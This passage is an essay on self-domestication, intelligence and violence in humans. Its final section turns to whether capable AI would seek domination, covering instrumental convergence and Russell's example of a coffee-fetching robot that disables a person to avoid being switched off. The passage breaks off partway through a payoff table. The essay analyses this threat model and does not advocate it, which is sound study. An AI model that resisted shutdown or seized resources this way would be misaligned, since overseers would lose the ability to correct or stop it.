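Belyaev began his experiment with farmed foxes, not wild ones. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the 1880s. A 1922 photograph shows one of the farmers holding a fox. Most of the traits that made the experiment famous, including white patches, had already appeared on the Canadian farms, so selection for tameness in Novosibirsk cannot have created them.

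Selection for tameness might still have made these traits more common. White patches appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the unselected ones, and curled tails in 9% and 1%. But both populations were small, so Lord and colleagues think chance could explain even large differences. They propose that a trait belongs to the syndrome only if it appears or spreads when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and is most common in the tamest individuals. They looked at foxes and seven other mammals and found no trait that met all three criteria, partly because nobody has collected the data. For most traits in the foxes, there are no figures on whether they are more common in the tamest individuals.

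Wright and colleagues replied in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) that these criteria are too strict and exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only trait all domestic animals share is tameness, which they share by definition. They also objected that many studies compare domestic animals with the wrong wild relatives. For example, one study of horses' brains compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which descend from early domestic horses.

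Later measurements of fox skulls support Lord and colleagues' account of the foxes' history. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) reports a larger difference between wild and farmed foxes than between farm foxes selected for tameness and unselected ones. Still, the unselected foxes fell between the wild and tame ones along the main direction of change, so selection for tameness may have changed skull shape further in the same direction. The samples were small.

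Experiments with other species may be more useful than further argument about foxes. *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* (2025) reports that breeding the wild ancestor of the chicken for tameness involved some of the same genomic regions linked to the changes in brain composition that came with domestication. This supports the idea that selection for tameness has wider effects, but it does not establish a single syndrome across species.

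Even if the syndrome is real, tameness may not be its cause. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, argue that the shared traits arise because life with people changes how males compete and how females choose mates. On their view, a shorter face would be a sign of changed competition for mates rather than direct evidence of a calmer temper. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* (2025) defends human self-domestication but acknowledges that not all domestic animals show the full set of traits and that experts disagree about the neural crest.

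This casts doubt on when our ancestors became calmer, but not on the fact that living people fight within their groups far less than chimpanzees do. If a short face is not a reliable sign of a calm temper, the change might have happened long before 300,000 years ago, and Wrangham admits that his date is still open to this challenge.

### Injured skulls and talking Neanderthals

In *Similar cranial trauma prevalence among Neanderthals and Upper Palaeolithic modern humans*, Beier and colleagues (2018) found skull injuries in about 5% of cases in each group, with more among males than females in both. One might expect a lower rate in modern humans if *Homo sapiens* became calmer than other humans.

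Wrangham replies that fighting injuries are hard to tell from hunting injuries, and that the lighter skulls of *Homo sapiens* may have broken more easily. His hypothesis also gives another reason not to expect a large difference. Ambushes and raids break skulls too, so if brawls became rarer while planned killings did not, the total number of skull injuries could stay much the same.

The ages of the injured are a little more suggestive. Beier's team reports in *Same but different* that Neanderthals who died before the age of 30 had more skull injuries than modern humans who died that young, while the older groups were similar. Neanderthals may have been injured earlier in life, as we would expect if their young men were more quarrelsome or took more risks in hunting. Or they may have been more likely to die in the years after an injury, in which case the difference would not be evidence about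 their temper.

Neanderthals are a bigger problem for the part of the argument that relies on language. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, notes that Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, made similar tools and produced beads, and that many researchers think they could speak. Yet they kept their heavy brows and large faces. If they could talk well enough to plot against a bully, language does not explain why only our ancestors changed.

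Wrangham's hypothesis requires *Homo sapiens* to have had much more sophisticated language than Neanderthals. He calls this plausible but hotly debated, and concedes that nobody has explained why our ancestors' language would have advanced further before self-domestication began.

McCall also objects that human faces kept shrinking into the last 12,000 years, long after everyone could talk. This objection is easier to answer, because executions continued too. Language could have started the process while other factors also affected its speed.

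### A calmer temper or better self-control

Shilton and colleagues think our ancestors mainly evolved better control over their emotions. People might still feel as much rage as chimpanzees but be much better at holding it in. Making complex stone tools and teaching others to make them both take patience. People who can manage their feelings are also better at hunting together and sharing childcare. Selection for these abilities could have reduced impulsive attacks without specifically favouring mild tempers.

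Shilton and colleagues point out that about 80% of domestic species have smaller brains than their wild relatives, whereas human brains grew for most of our evolution and shrank by about 10% only in the last 10,000 years. They compare people to wolves more than to dogs, because wolves hunt and raise their pups as a pack and cooperate with each other better than dogs do. Emotional control would also help explain why people can be patient at home and extremely cruel elsewhere, because someone who can restrain aggression in one setting can work it up in another.

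Wrangham objects that an alpha male with excellent self-control would still gain by attacking anyone who threatened his status. That is a good argument for some kind of punishment, but it does not show that punishment produced a milder temper. A man who hid his rage would have been as safe from execution as one who felt none. Executions could therefore have selected for self-control, which in turn, according to *Honor in the Wild*, helped our ancestors work together to shun or kill bullies.

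So the two accounts can share a cause but differ on whether temper or only self-control changed. This matters to the question of intelligence because, if only self-control changed, much of our peacefulness depends on a mental ability that can fail, or that people can use to wait for a better moment to attack. If temper changed, people are less aggressive even when they are not thinking. One way to tell would be to study people whose self-control is impaired, for example by alcohol or brain injury, and see how much of the difference from chimpanzees remains.

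### Female choice, shared childcare and crowding

Perhaps women preferred gentler men, who would make better fathers. In support of this, Gleeson and Kushnick found in 2018 that men are shorter relative to women in societies where women have higher status and, presumably, more freedom to choose their partners. Wrangham objects that before men became gentler, a violent male could have ignored a woman's preference, as male chimpanzees and chacma baboons often do, so she would have needed allies to refuse him. He accepts that female choice probably became more important once men had become gentler.

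Another possibility is cooperative breeding, in which mothers rely on others to help raise their young. A mother has to let other adults handle her infant, and they have to tolerate it, so fear and quick tempers become a disadvantage. *Human Amygdala Volumetric Patterns Convergently Evolved in Cooperatively Breeding and Domesticated Species* (Cerrito and Burkart, 2023) looked for traces of this in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and aggression, by comparing 64 animals from 17 mammal species. The amygdala's lateral nucleus, which receives information about threats, was about 35% larger relative to its surroundings in both domestic species and cooperative breeders than in species that were neither.

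Humans have an enlarged lateral nucleus too, but because both groups share this trait, it is not evidence of which route our ancestors took. Each group also included only three species. Cerrito and Burkart think cooperative breeding better explains why people actively help each other, since most domestic animals are not especially helpful.

Wrangham rejects cooperative breeding as the main cause partly because its supporters date it to almost two million years ago, far too early for a change that began around 300,000 years ago. But the 300,000-year date comes from fossil faces, and if those are a poor guide to temper, this objection is much weaker. He also objects that wolves breed cooperatively, yet male wolves are still often aggressive. That objection does not depend on the date.

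McCall's own explanation is population density. He analysed records of recent hunter-gatherer societies, leaving out those that lived mainly by fishing. In his statistical model, each additional person per square kilometre was associated with a fall of about 74% in the percentage of marriages that were polygamous and about 43% in the gap between the ages at which men and women first married. Where a few older men have several wives, many young men have none, which gives them more reason to fight. Denser populations might have reduced this competition for wives and so favoured calmer men. Because density can rise gradually, this could explain why faces kept shrinking.

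Genetic estimates suggest that the human population fell between 200,000 and 50,000 years ago, which fits poorly with steady self-domestication through crowding. McCall himself says much of what researchers believe about Pleistocene population sizes is speculative, and he thinks the evidence is strongest for much later periods.

Self-domestication may have had causes other than executions. *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development* (2026), for instance, lists changes in foraging, a worsening climate, the settlement of new territories and shared parenting as possible causes, and does not mention executions. The estimate of one death in 5,000 also applies to any equally strong and steady pressure against impulsive aggression, including a slight preference for gentle husbands. Several weak pressures could also have worked together. Unlike the other explanations, executions explain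 how a group could stop a strong man who ignored everyone else's wishes. Recent hunter-gatherers did execute such men, but there is no direct evidence that anyone did so 300,000 years ago.

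## Intelligence and violence among living people

Living people can take intelligence tests, and some countries keep both the scores and the court records. Researchers can use these to study directly whether people who reason better attack less, instead of relying on brain size as they do for people who died 300,000 years ago.

### Test scores and violent crime

Sweden used to test the intelligence of nearly all its young men when they reported for conscription at about 18. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with convictions for violent crime up to 2009. Violent crime included homicide, assault, robbery, threats and arson, but not sexual crimes.

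The test used a nine-point scale on which two points equal one standard deviation, or about 15 IQ points. Among the brothers analysed, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2, and men with at least one averaged 3.8. The risk fell at every step up the scale, so a small group with very low scores can't explain the pattern. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* also reports a mostly straight-line relationship among Finnish men, with some bending at the lowest and highest scores.

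A poor or chaotic home might both lower a boy's score and make him violent. In Sweden, adjusting for household income, single motherhood and town size made almost no difference to the link between scores and violence. But those are crude measures of a childhood, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing, including parts that the study didn't measure.

| Comparison | Change per test point | 95% interval |
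|---|---|---|
| Full brothers, treated as unrelated men | −0.19 | −0.19 to −0.18 |
| The same men, allowing for measured childhood circumstances | −0.18 | −0.18 to −0.17 |
| Within pairs of half-brothers raised apart | −0.16 | −0.18 to −0.14 |
| Within pairs of half-brothers raised together | −0.13 | −0.15 to −0.11 |
| Within pairs of full brothers | −0.10 | −0.11 to −0.09 |

These figures are probit coefficients. The probit model assumes that each man has an underlying tendency towards conviction, and the coefficient is the change in that tendency, in standard deviations, for each extra point on the test. If a man has a 5% risk of ever having a violent conviction, the −0.19 figure implies a risk of about 10% for a man who scores two points lower. The −0.10 figure, which compares full brothers, implies a risk of about 7.4%.

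Part of that drop comes from errors in the test, which matter more when comparing brothers because the real differences between them are smaller. Frisell and colleagues calculated that a reasonably reliable test would give a figure between −0.14 and −0.17 for full brothers if family background played no part. The actual figure was −0.10, so something that brothers share when they grow up together, perhaps the way their parents treated them, probably explains some of the association, but most of it remains.

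The remaining association may still not be an effect of intelligence. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, and they can differ in impulsivity as much as in test scores. Frisell and colleagues accept that impulsivity or weak executive functioning might explain the association. If so, men with low scores are more violent because they act before they think, and improving their abstract reasoning would not make them less violent.

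#### Crimes that never reach a court

Conviction records can also mislead because more intelligent offenders may be better at avoiding conviction. In *The role of verbal intelligence in becoming a successful criminal*, Boccio, Beaver and Schwartz (2018) used a long-running American survey and found that people with higher verbal scores were more likely to avoid arrest for their crimes. If both men in the example above were equally likely to commit a single violent offence, the higher-scoring man's chance of conviction would need to be only about a third lower to produce the whole gap between 5% and 7.4%.

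Police solve a much larger share of killings than of assaults, so homicide convictions help test whether low scorers seem more violent only because they are caught more often. If so, convicted killers should have scored closer to other men than the men convicted of assault did. They averaged 3.6, slightly below the assault group. Differences in detection therefore probably exaggerate the link between low scores and violence but don't fully explain it.

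Surveys that ask people about their own crimes do not rely on the courts, but they have other problems. In a book described by Quartz, the criminologist James Oleson compared the self-reported offences of 465 adults with an average IQ of 149 with those of a control group. He suggests that geniuses do tend to break the law. Most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society for people with exceptionally high IQs, and a few were in prison. People who join such a society and then volunteer for a study of crime may not resemble other clever people.

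### Planned violence and manipulative people

Choosing between the pacifying and strategic hypotheses requires knowing whether low scores go with planned violence as well as impulsive violence. The Swedish records don't classify crimes by degree of planning, but robbery is usually an attack for gain, and men with robbery convictions also averaged 3.6. This is some evidence that low scores go with proactive violence too, although a street robbery may take little planning.

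Hanlon, Brook and colleagues (2013), in *Neuropsychological and Intellectual Differences Between Types of Murderers*, tested the distinction more directly by sorting 77 murderers into those who had killed impulsively and those who had carried out a plan. The impulsive killers had an average IQ of 79 and the planners 93. The planners also did better on memory, attention and executive functioning, and most of the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for background.

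This fits the idea that intelligence changes the form of violence, since the more intelligent killers were the ones who planned. But the planners were below the population average of 100, so these figures are no evidence that high intelligence makes people more likely to plan a murder. They also leave out anyone who planned well enough to escape suspicion.

Studies of young people mostly measure executive functioning rather than intelligence, and their results conflict. *Proactive and Reactive Aggression Subgroups in Typically Developing Children* tested 110 English children aged nine to 11, who had to rebuild a tower of disks in as few moves as possible and name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word. Poor planning and poor inhibition distinguished the children who were only reactively aggressive. Children who showed both reactive and proactive aggression did about as well on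 these tasks as peaceful children, but were more callous.

*The longitudinal relationship between executive dysfunction and reactive and proactive aggression* found that weak executive functioning predicted both kinds of aggression in Chinese adolescents. *Caregivers’ Grit Moderates the Relationship Between Children’s Executive Function and Aggression* found that better planners were less proactively aggressive, but it found no clear link between planning and reactive aggression. This is nearly the opposite of the English result, possibly because the participants were aged 8 to 19 and took a different test. None of the three studies suggests that good planners are more prone to planned aggression than other children.

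#### The dark triad

Researchers can also look for the disposition itself. Psychologists call three personality traits associated with exploiting other people the "dark triad": Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate), narcissism (self-importance and entitlement) and psychopathy (a lack of remorse and empathy, often with impulsiveness).

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people, excluding prisoners and psychiatric patients. The average correlations between intelligence and Dark Triad traits lay between −0.05 and 0.03, too small to support either of two reasonable hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people might have more of these traits because they can exploit others with less harm to themselves. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less able people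 might turn to manipulation because they can't get ahead in more respectable ways.

*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies, many of them of offenders, and found that Machiavellianism and narcissism were unrelated to intelligence. Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 with intelligence, which accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in psychopathy. That small link came from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and a talent for manipulation were unrelated to intelligence.

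In the same work, Michels pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people, and found a stronger correlation for psychopathy, −0.32. Individual studies of prisoners may cover too narrow a range of people to show the full association. Michels puts more trust in the larger analysis, which seems right, but the gap between the two results is uncomfortably large. A smaller survey by the organisation Clearer Thinking found that people with higher IQs were somewhat less narcissistic and less sadistic, but again not less Machiavellian.

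This evidence comes from questionnaires and interviews, and clever manipulators have an obvious reason to lie in both. Unless such lying is common enough to hide a real link, the wish to manipulate people is about equally common among more and less intelligent people. That is what we would expect if intelligence makes people better at getting what they want without changing what they want. It is little reassurance about intelligent manipulators, who may be better at manipulating others.

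Intelligent people may also have less need for violence. Someone who can cheat people with a misleading contract doesn't have to rob them. Records of violent crime leave out fraud, unreported blackmail and employers who cheat their workers, all of which can give one person lasting control over what others need. They also usually leave out a minister who orders a massacre, because his own courts are unlikely to try him. The Swedish data are good evidence that intelligent men commit fewer ordinary violent crimes, but much weaker evidence that they do less harm.

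### Why cooperation can pay

Intelligence might also reduce conflict by helping people see what they gain from cooperating. Economists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what a player earns.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
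| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A player always gets more by defecting, 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. So a selfish player who thinks clearly will defect in a single game between strangers.

The calculation changes when the game is repeated. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before it, where δ is between 0 and 1. In laboratory experiments, δ is usually the probability that the game continues for another round. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever.

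- Cooperating throughout is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ).
- Defecting now earns T once and P in every later round, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ).
- Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that value, cooperation and defection are both worth 6. If δ is 0.75, cooperation is worth 12 and defection 8. If δ is 0.25, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3.

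Under this formula, players who don't like each other can still cooperate, but they must look past the current round, and each must be able to hurt the other by withdrawing cooperation. If a player could still earn 2.9 a round after his partner turned against him, the threshold would rise to 2/2.1, or about 0.95. A person whom retaliation would barely hurt therefore has little selfish reason to cooperate, however far ahead he can see.

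### What more intelligent groups do

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested these ideas with students at the University of Warwick in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. The students took a test of abstract reasoning and returned two days later to play repeated games in groups of similar ability, without being told how the groups had been chosen. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, and after each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

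The groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. The high scorers earned more as a result.

Students in the high-scoring groups don't seem to have been nicer. When Proto and colleagues asked the students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good, the two sets of groups gave similar answers. But after both partners had cooperated, students in the low-scoring groups were more likely to defect, which gained them two extra points immediately but lost them far more later. The researchers compare this to a known lapse in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Students in the high-scoring groups were, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who had defected.

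Two further results support this reading. In a game called the stag hunt, where nobody gains by breaking a successful agreement, high and low scorers cooperated about equally. And when the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 50%, cooperation was mostly low in both groups. Cooperation could in theory have lasted, since the threshold was only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08, but only between people who expected it of each other. A student who cooperated with a defector got 12 instead of 25, and could now expect fewer rounds in which to make up the loss.

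Low scorers earned more in mixed groups than among themselves. Everyone's earnings in the mixed groups tended to rise and converge, which Proto and colleagues take as evidence that the cleverer students were not exploiting the others.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, however, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that players cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they learned each other's scores, because more intelligent players trusted a less able partner less. They also used the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players gain by coordinating but each prefers a different outcome, like a couple who want to spend an evening together but disagree about where to go. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred.

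So the same ability that helps equals keep a bargain can lead someone to push harder against a partner he thinks is weaker. The players were students playing for about £20, and a stubborn choice in a game is very different from domination. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that intelligent people who cooperate with each other would also cooperate with everyone else.

### Whether thinking makes people selfish

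Many real problems involve more than two people, and economists model these with the public goods game. Four players might each receive 40 cents and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If all four give everything, each ends up with 80 cents. If one keeps his money while the others give theirs, he ends up with 100 cents and they get 60. A player gets back only half a cent for every cent he contributes, so a selfish player gives nothing.

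David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak used this game in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). People who decided quickly gave more than people who decided slowly. To find out whether speed was the cause, they made some players answer within ten seconds and others wait at least that long. The hurried players gave more. Rand and his colleagues thought that people learn in daily life that cooperating usually benefits them, so they cooperate out of habit in a one-off game with strangers unless they have time to notice that it doesn't benefit them there.

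The finding that deliberation makes people less generous has not held up well. If it were true, the ability to reason might also make people less generous, at least when nobody can retaliate. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the experiments in 2017 under a preregistered plan. Among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones gave about ten percentage points more, not far below the original 15. But about two-thirds of the hurried players had missed the deadline, and when the laboratories counted everyone, there was essentially no difference (−0.4 points). Excluding the slow players had probably left a group who were already inclined to give.

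Rand's 2016 review of 67 studies found more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, but only in games where cooperating could not benefit the player later. A 2020 meta-analysis led by Amanda Kvarven found that most of the remaining effect came from experiments that told people to rely on their emotions. Such instructions may simply hint that the experimenter wants generosity.

The case that thinking makes people greedy is therefore weak, and thinking for longer is not the same as thinking better. Outside the laboratory, Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports on a large study that linked higher intelligence to voting and giving to charity. That too is a correlation, and giving to charity is weak evidence of how someone would treat a rival.

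### Pinker's escalator of reason

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known argument that intelligence makes whole societies less violent. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), he argues that violence has declined over thousands of years and attributes the decline to several causes, including states, trade, the growing influence of women, wider sympathy for strangers and the "escalator of reason", a phrase from the philosopher Peter Singer.

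Pinker's argument starts from the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores of about three points a decade through the 20th century. He writes that an average teenager today would have an IQ of 130 by the standards of 1910. The biggest gains were on questions that require abstract thought, such as what two things have in common, and he credits schooling and the spread of scientific ways of thinking.

He then argues that abstract thought weakens the case for violence. If I ask you not to hurt me, I have to give a reason that you could accept. "Because I am me" isn't enough, since you could say the same. Any reason that protects me will also protect you, so people who argue for long enough should arrive at rules against harming anyone. Abstract thought also lets people see a feud as a prisoner's dilemma and look for a way out, such as a court or a treaty. As evidence, he cites findings that people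 with high test scores commit less crime and cooperate more in games, and that education is linked to democracy.

Pinker knows that reason can serve any purpose, so he adds two conditions. People who reason must care about their own welfare, and they must live among others who can affect it. His argument depends heavily on the second condition, which also makes cooperation worthwhile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Many of history's victims could not meet that condition. Europeans who enslaved Africans, for example, did not depend on their victims' consent to rules against violence. Someone who cares about consistency for its own sake would still be moved by the argument, but then his values restrain him, and he uses reason to work out what they imply.

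The timing also fits poorly with the idea that rising intelligence reduced violence. Historians estimate that western Europe had 20 to 40 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages and about one by the mid-20th century. Most of that fall came before mass schooling and IQ tests. In the United States, the homicide rate roughly doubled between 1960 and 1980 while IQ scores kept rising.

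The comparison of Swedish brothers gives a rough idea of how much a rise in scores could reduce violence. If the whole figure of −0.10 reflects a real effect of intelligence, a rise of 30 IQ points, or four points on the Swedish scale, would cut a man's risk of a violent conviction from 5% to about 2%. That is a substantial fall, but much smaller than Europe's twentyfold or greater fall in homicide. The estimate is also generous to Pinker's argument, because researchers disagree about how much of the Flynn effect reflects better reasoning and how much reflects familiarity with tests.

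### The argument over war statistics

Pinker's critics have focused more on whether violence has declined at all. He estimates from archaeological sites that war caused about 15% of deaths in societies without states, while war, genocide and related famines caused about 3% in the 20th century. Brian Ferguson, the anthropologist who disputes that killing is normal among chimpanzees, argued in 2013 that Pinker's list of archaeological sites was full of unusually violent ones.

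Measuring war deaths as a share of the population also makes big societies look more peaceful. A village of 100 people can send 25 to fight its neighbours and lose five of them, or 5% of its population. A country of 100 million would have to lose five million people to match that, and few wars are that large. Rahul Oka and colleagues found in 2017 that the share of people who fight and the share who die both tend to fall as populations grow, among small societies and states alike. A lower percentage may therefore reflect a society's size rather than the peacefulness of its members. The percentage is still the right measure of an ordinary person's risk of a violent death.

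The absence of war between great powers since 1945 is hard to interpret because a few enormous wars account for most deaths, and long quiet periods are common in such data even when nothing has changed. In 2018 Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and calculated that the post-war peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from chance. In 2020 Céline Cunen and two colleagues looked at the full range of wars rather than focusing on the largest, and found that wars probably did become less deadly around 1950.

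The long fall in European homicide is well established, while a decline in war is possible but unproven. Many homicides begin as quarrels, whereas wars take planning, so the evidence of a decline looks stronger for reactive aggression than for proactive aggression. This is much as the strategic hypothesis would predict, though courts, police and nuclear weapons could also have produced this pattern.

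### States and organised killing

The strongest rival explanation for the decline in homicide is the state. Pinker also gives it a large role, and it fits the finding by Gómez and colleagues that rates of lethal violence were lower in states than in chiefdoms. A ruler who punishes murder gives everyone a reason not to kill, including people who never reason about morality. Intelligence helped to create courts and tax offices, but fear of punishment can stop people from killing without making them gentler.

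States also kill. In *The Rise of Organised Brutality* (2017), the sociologist Siniša Malešević argues that people's capacity for organised violence has grown with the power of their institutions, even where daily life has become safer. Zygmunt Bauman made a related argument in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), that the genocide depended on timetables, files, a division of labour and officials who solved each technical problem in front of them, and was not a return to savagery. In his account, this organisation meant that many of those responsible never had to use physical violence themselves.

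At the Wannsee conference in January 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, about half of the 15 participants held doctorates. When the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, they averaged about 128, and the lowest scorer, the propagandist Julius Streicher, got 106. These scores show that high intelligence is not enough to prevent atrocity. They don't show that intelligence made the men murderous, since the leaders of most governments would probably do well on such a test.

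Defenders of Pinker can rightly answer that the Nazis reasoned badly, since their racial theories were false, and better biology might have persuaded some of their followers. But much of the killing did not rest on a factual mistake. Germany's planners wanted land and food in the east, and they expected millions of people there to starve so that Germans could have both. Correcting the racial theories would not by itself have changed what the planners wanted.

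Pinker also cites a comparison of American presidents in which those with higher estimated IQs presided over fewer battle deaths. He concedes that the result depends on three clever post-war presidents, Kennedy, Carter and Clinton, who avoided major wars. That is too few to settle the matter, and Kennedy is an awkward example. Several of the advisers he chose for their brilliance, the subject of the journalist David Halberstam's book *The Best and the Brightest*, later escalated the war in Vietnam under his successor.

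Crime statistics can't settle whether greater intelligence reduces aggression or makes it more strategic, because they describe what individuals do when the state forbids violence, whereas in a war or genocide the state demands it and a few people decide for millions. An intelligent population may contain very few men who would start a bar fight and still supply the engineers, lawyers and logistics officers that a campaign of killing needs.

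## The dispute over whether capable AI would seek domination

Some scientists expect capable AI to be very good at its work but have no ambitions of its own, like an engineer who designs weapons for a government and leaves the choice of targets to others. Others think that almost any difficult task would give a capable system a reason to take control from people. The two camps disagree mainly about where a wish for control comes from.

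### The argument from evolution

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argues that people who fear an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, an intelligent agent's goals have to come from somewhere other than its intelligence. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, made much the same case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

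1. Intelligence gives an agent the means to reach its goals, but not the goals themselves.
2. People want to dominate each other because natural selection built that drive into a primate that lives in hierarchies.
3. AI systems do not have that evolutionary history.
4. So intelligence alone gives no reason to expect AI systems to seek domination.

The first premise extends to machines the hypothesis that intelligence makes an agent better at pursuing its goals without changing them. Bonobos and chimpanzees support this hypothesis, because they have similar minds but differ greatly in how much they kill. So does the finding that more and less intelligent people are about equally likely to have a taste for manipulation. The hypothesis claims less than Pinker's "escalator of reason", which works only among people who can affect each other's welfare. That condition might not hold for a very powerful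 machine, which might have little to fear from anyone.

The second premise is plausible too, but some of the examples used to support it are poor. Zador and LeCun note that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while males fight for mates, and conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Pinker suggests that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. But female meerkats kill each other's pups, and female bonobos outrank most males. These examples also mostly concern dominance, or social rank, rather than domination, or taking control. An AI system could take control of a power grid without caring about its rank.

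Pinker also expected AI to progress slowly enough for engineers to add safeguards at every stage. Progress has been much faster than he expected, which leaves engineers less time for this trial and error. But this doesn't affect the four steps above, which would hold for a machine of any ability.

The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. The premises rule out an inherited drive for control, but an agent might want control for some other reason.

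### Whether the smartest people rule

LeCun returned to the subject on social media in 2023, calling it a fallacy to equate intelligence with dominance. He said that even among people, the smartest are not the ones who dominate or who most want to. Politicians and business leaders often have staff who are cleverer than they are, and most of these staff do not want to take over. LeCun expects people to design AI systems to be like these staff.

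Neither LeCun's post nor his article with Zador gives data on the intelligence of leaders. Even if very few leaders are among the smartest people, intelligence could still help a great deal in gaining power. Suppose people in the top 1% for intelligence are ten times as likely as anyone else to become head of a government. Out of every 10,000 people, 100 are in the top group and 9,900 are not, so the top group would supply (100 × 10) ÷ (100 × 10 + 9,900), or about 9%, of the leaders. LeCun's observation would still be true, because more than 90% of leaders would come from outside the top group.

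The example works better as evidence about what people want. Many highly intelligent people would rather do research than run a country, so intelligence doesn't automatically produce political ambition. But staff members also have practical reasons not to overthrow their employer. They would need allies, could go to prison, and are not much more capable than the people who would try to stop them.

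Species differ in intelligence much more than people do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) discusses the argument that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how people evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. LeCun may therefore be right that we can build a brilliant assistant with no wish to take over, but we can't learn how to do it from the existence of brilliant people who lack that wish.

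### Power as a means to other goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with something else. The thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because these would help in a wide range of situations.

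Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both benefit from more money and computing power, and neither could finish its work if people switched it off.

Bostrom also accepts the first premise of the argument from evolution. His "orthogonality thesis" is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pinker finds the separation of intelligence and goals reassuring, since a clever machine need not want to rule. Bostrom worries that such a machine need not care about people either, and might seek power simply because power is useful.

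This kind of power-seeking would resemble proactive aggression, but without anger or a wish for status. Unlike a chimpanzee that attacks a lone stranger, the agent would not need an evolved desire to attack.

Carlsmith gives a small example of machines learning to value resources. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the hiders learned to build barriers out of boxes and to take the ramps before the seekers could use them to climb over. But the researchers had set up the game to see whether tool use would emerge, and moving a ramp in a game is very different from taking power over people.

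### The robot that fetches coffee

After the article *Don't Fear the Terminator* appeared, LeCun and Zador debated it on Facebook with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that disables the person. Its best policy is to press the button, however small the chance that the person would interfere. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power to do this.

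Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. LeCun objected that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine such a crude objective. An example with invented numbers shows how much each objection proves. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 1% chance that the person switches it off.

| Situation | Value of leaving the person alone | Value of attacking |
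|---|---|---|
| Russell's case: attacking is free of risk | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attacking brings a 5% risk that others stop the robot | 0.99 | 0.95 |
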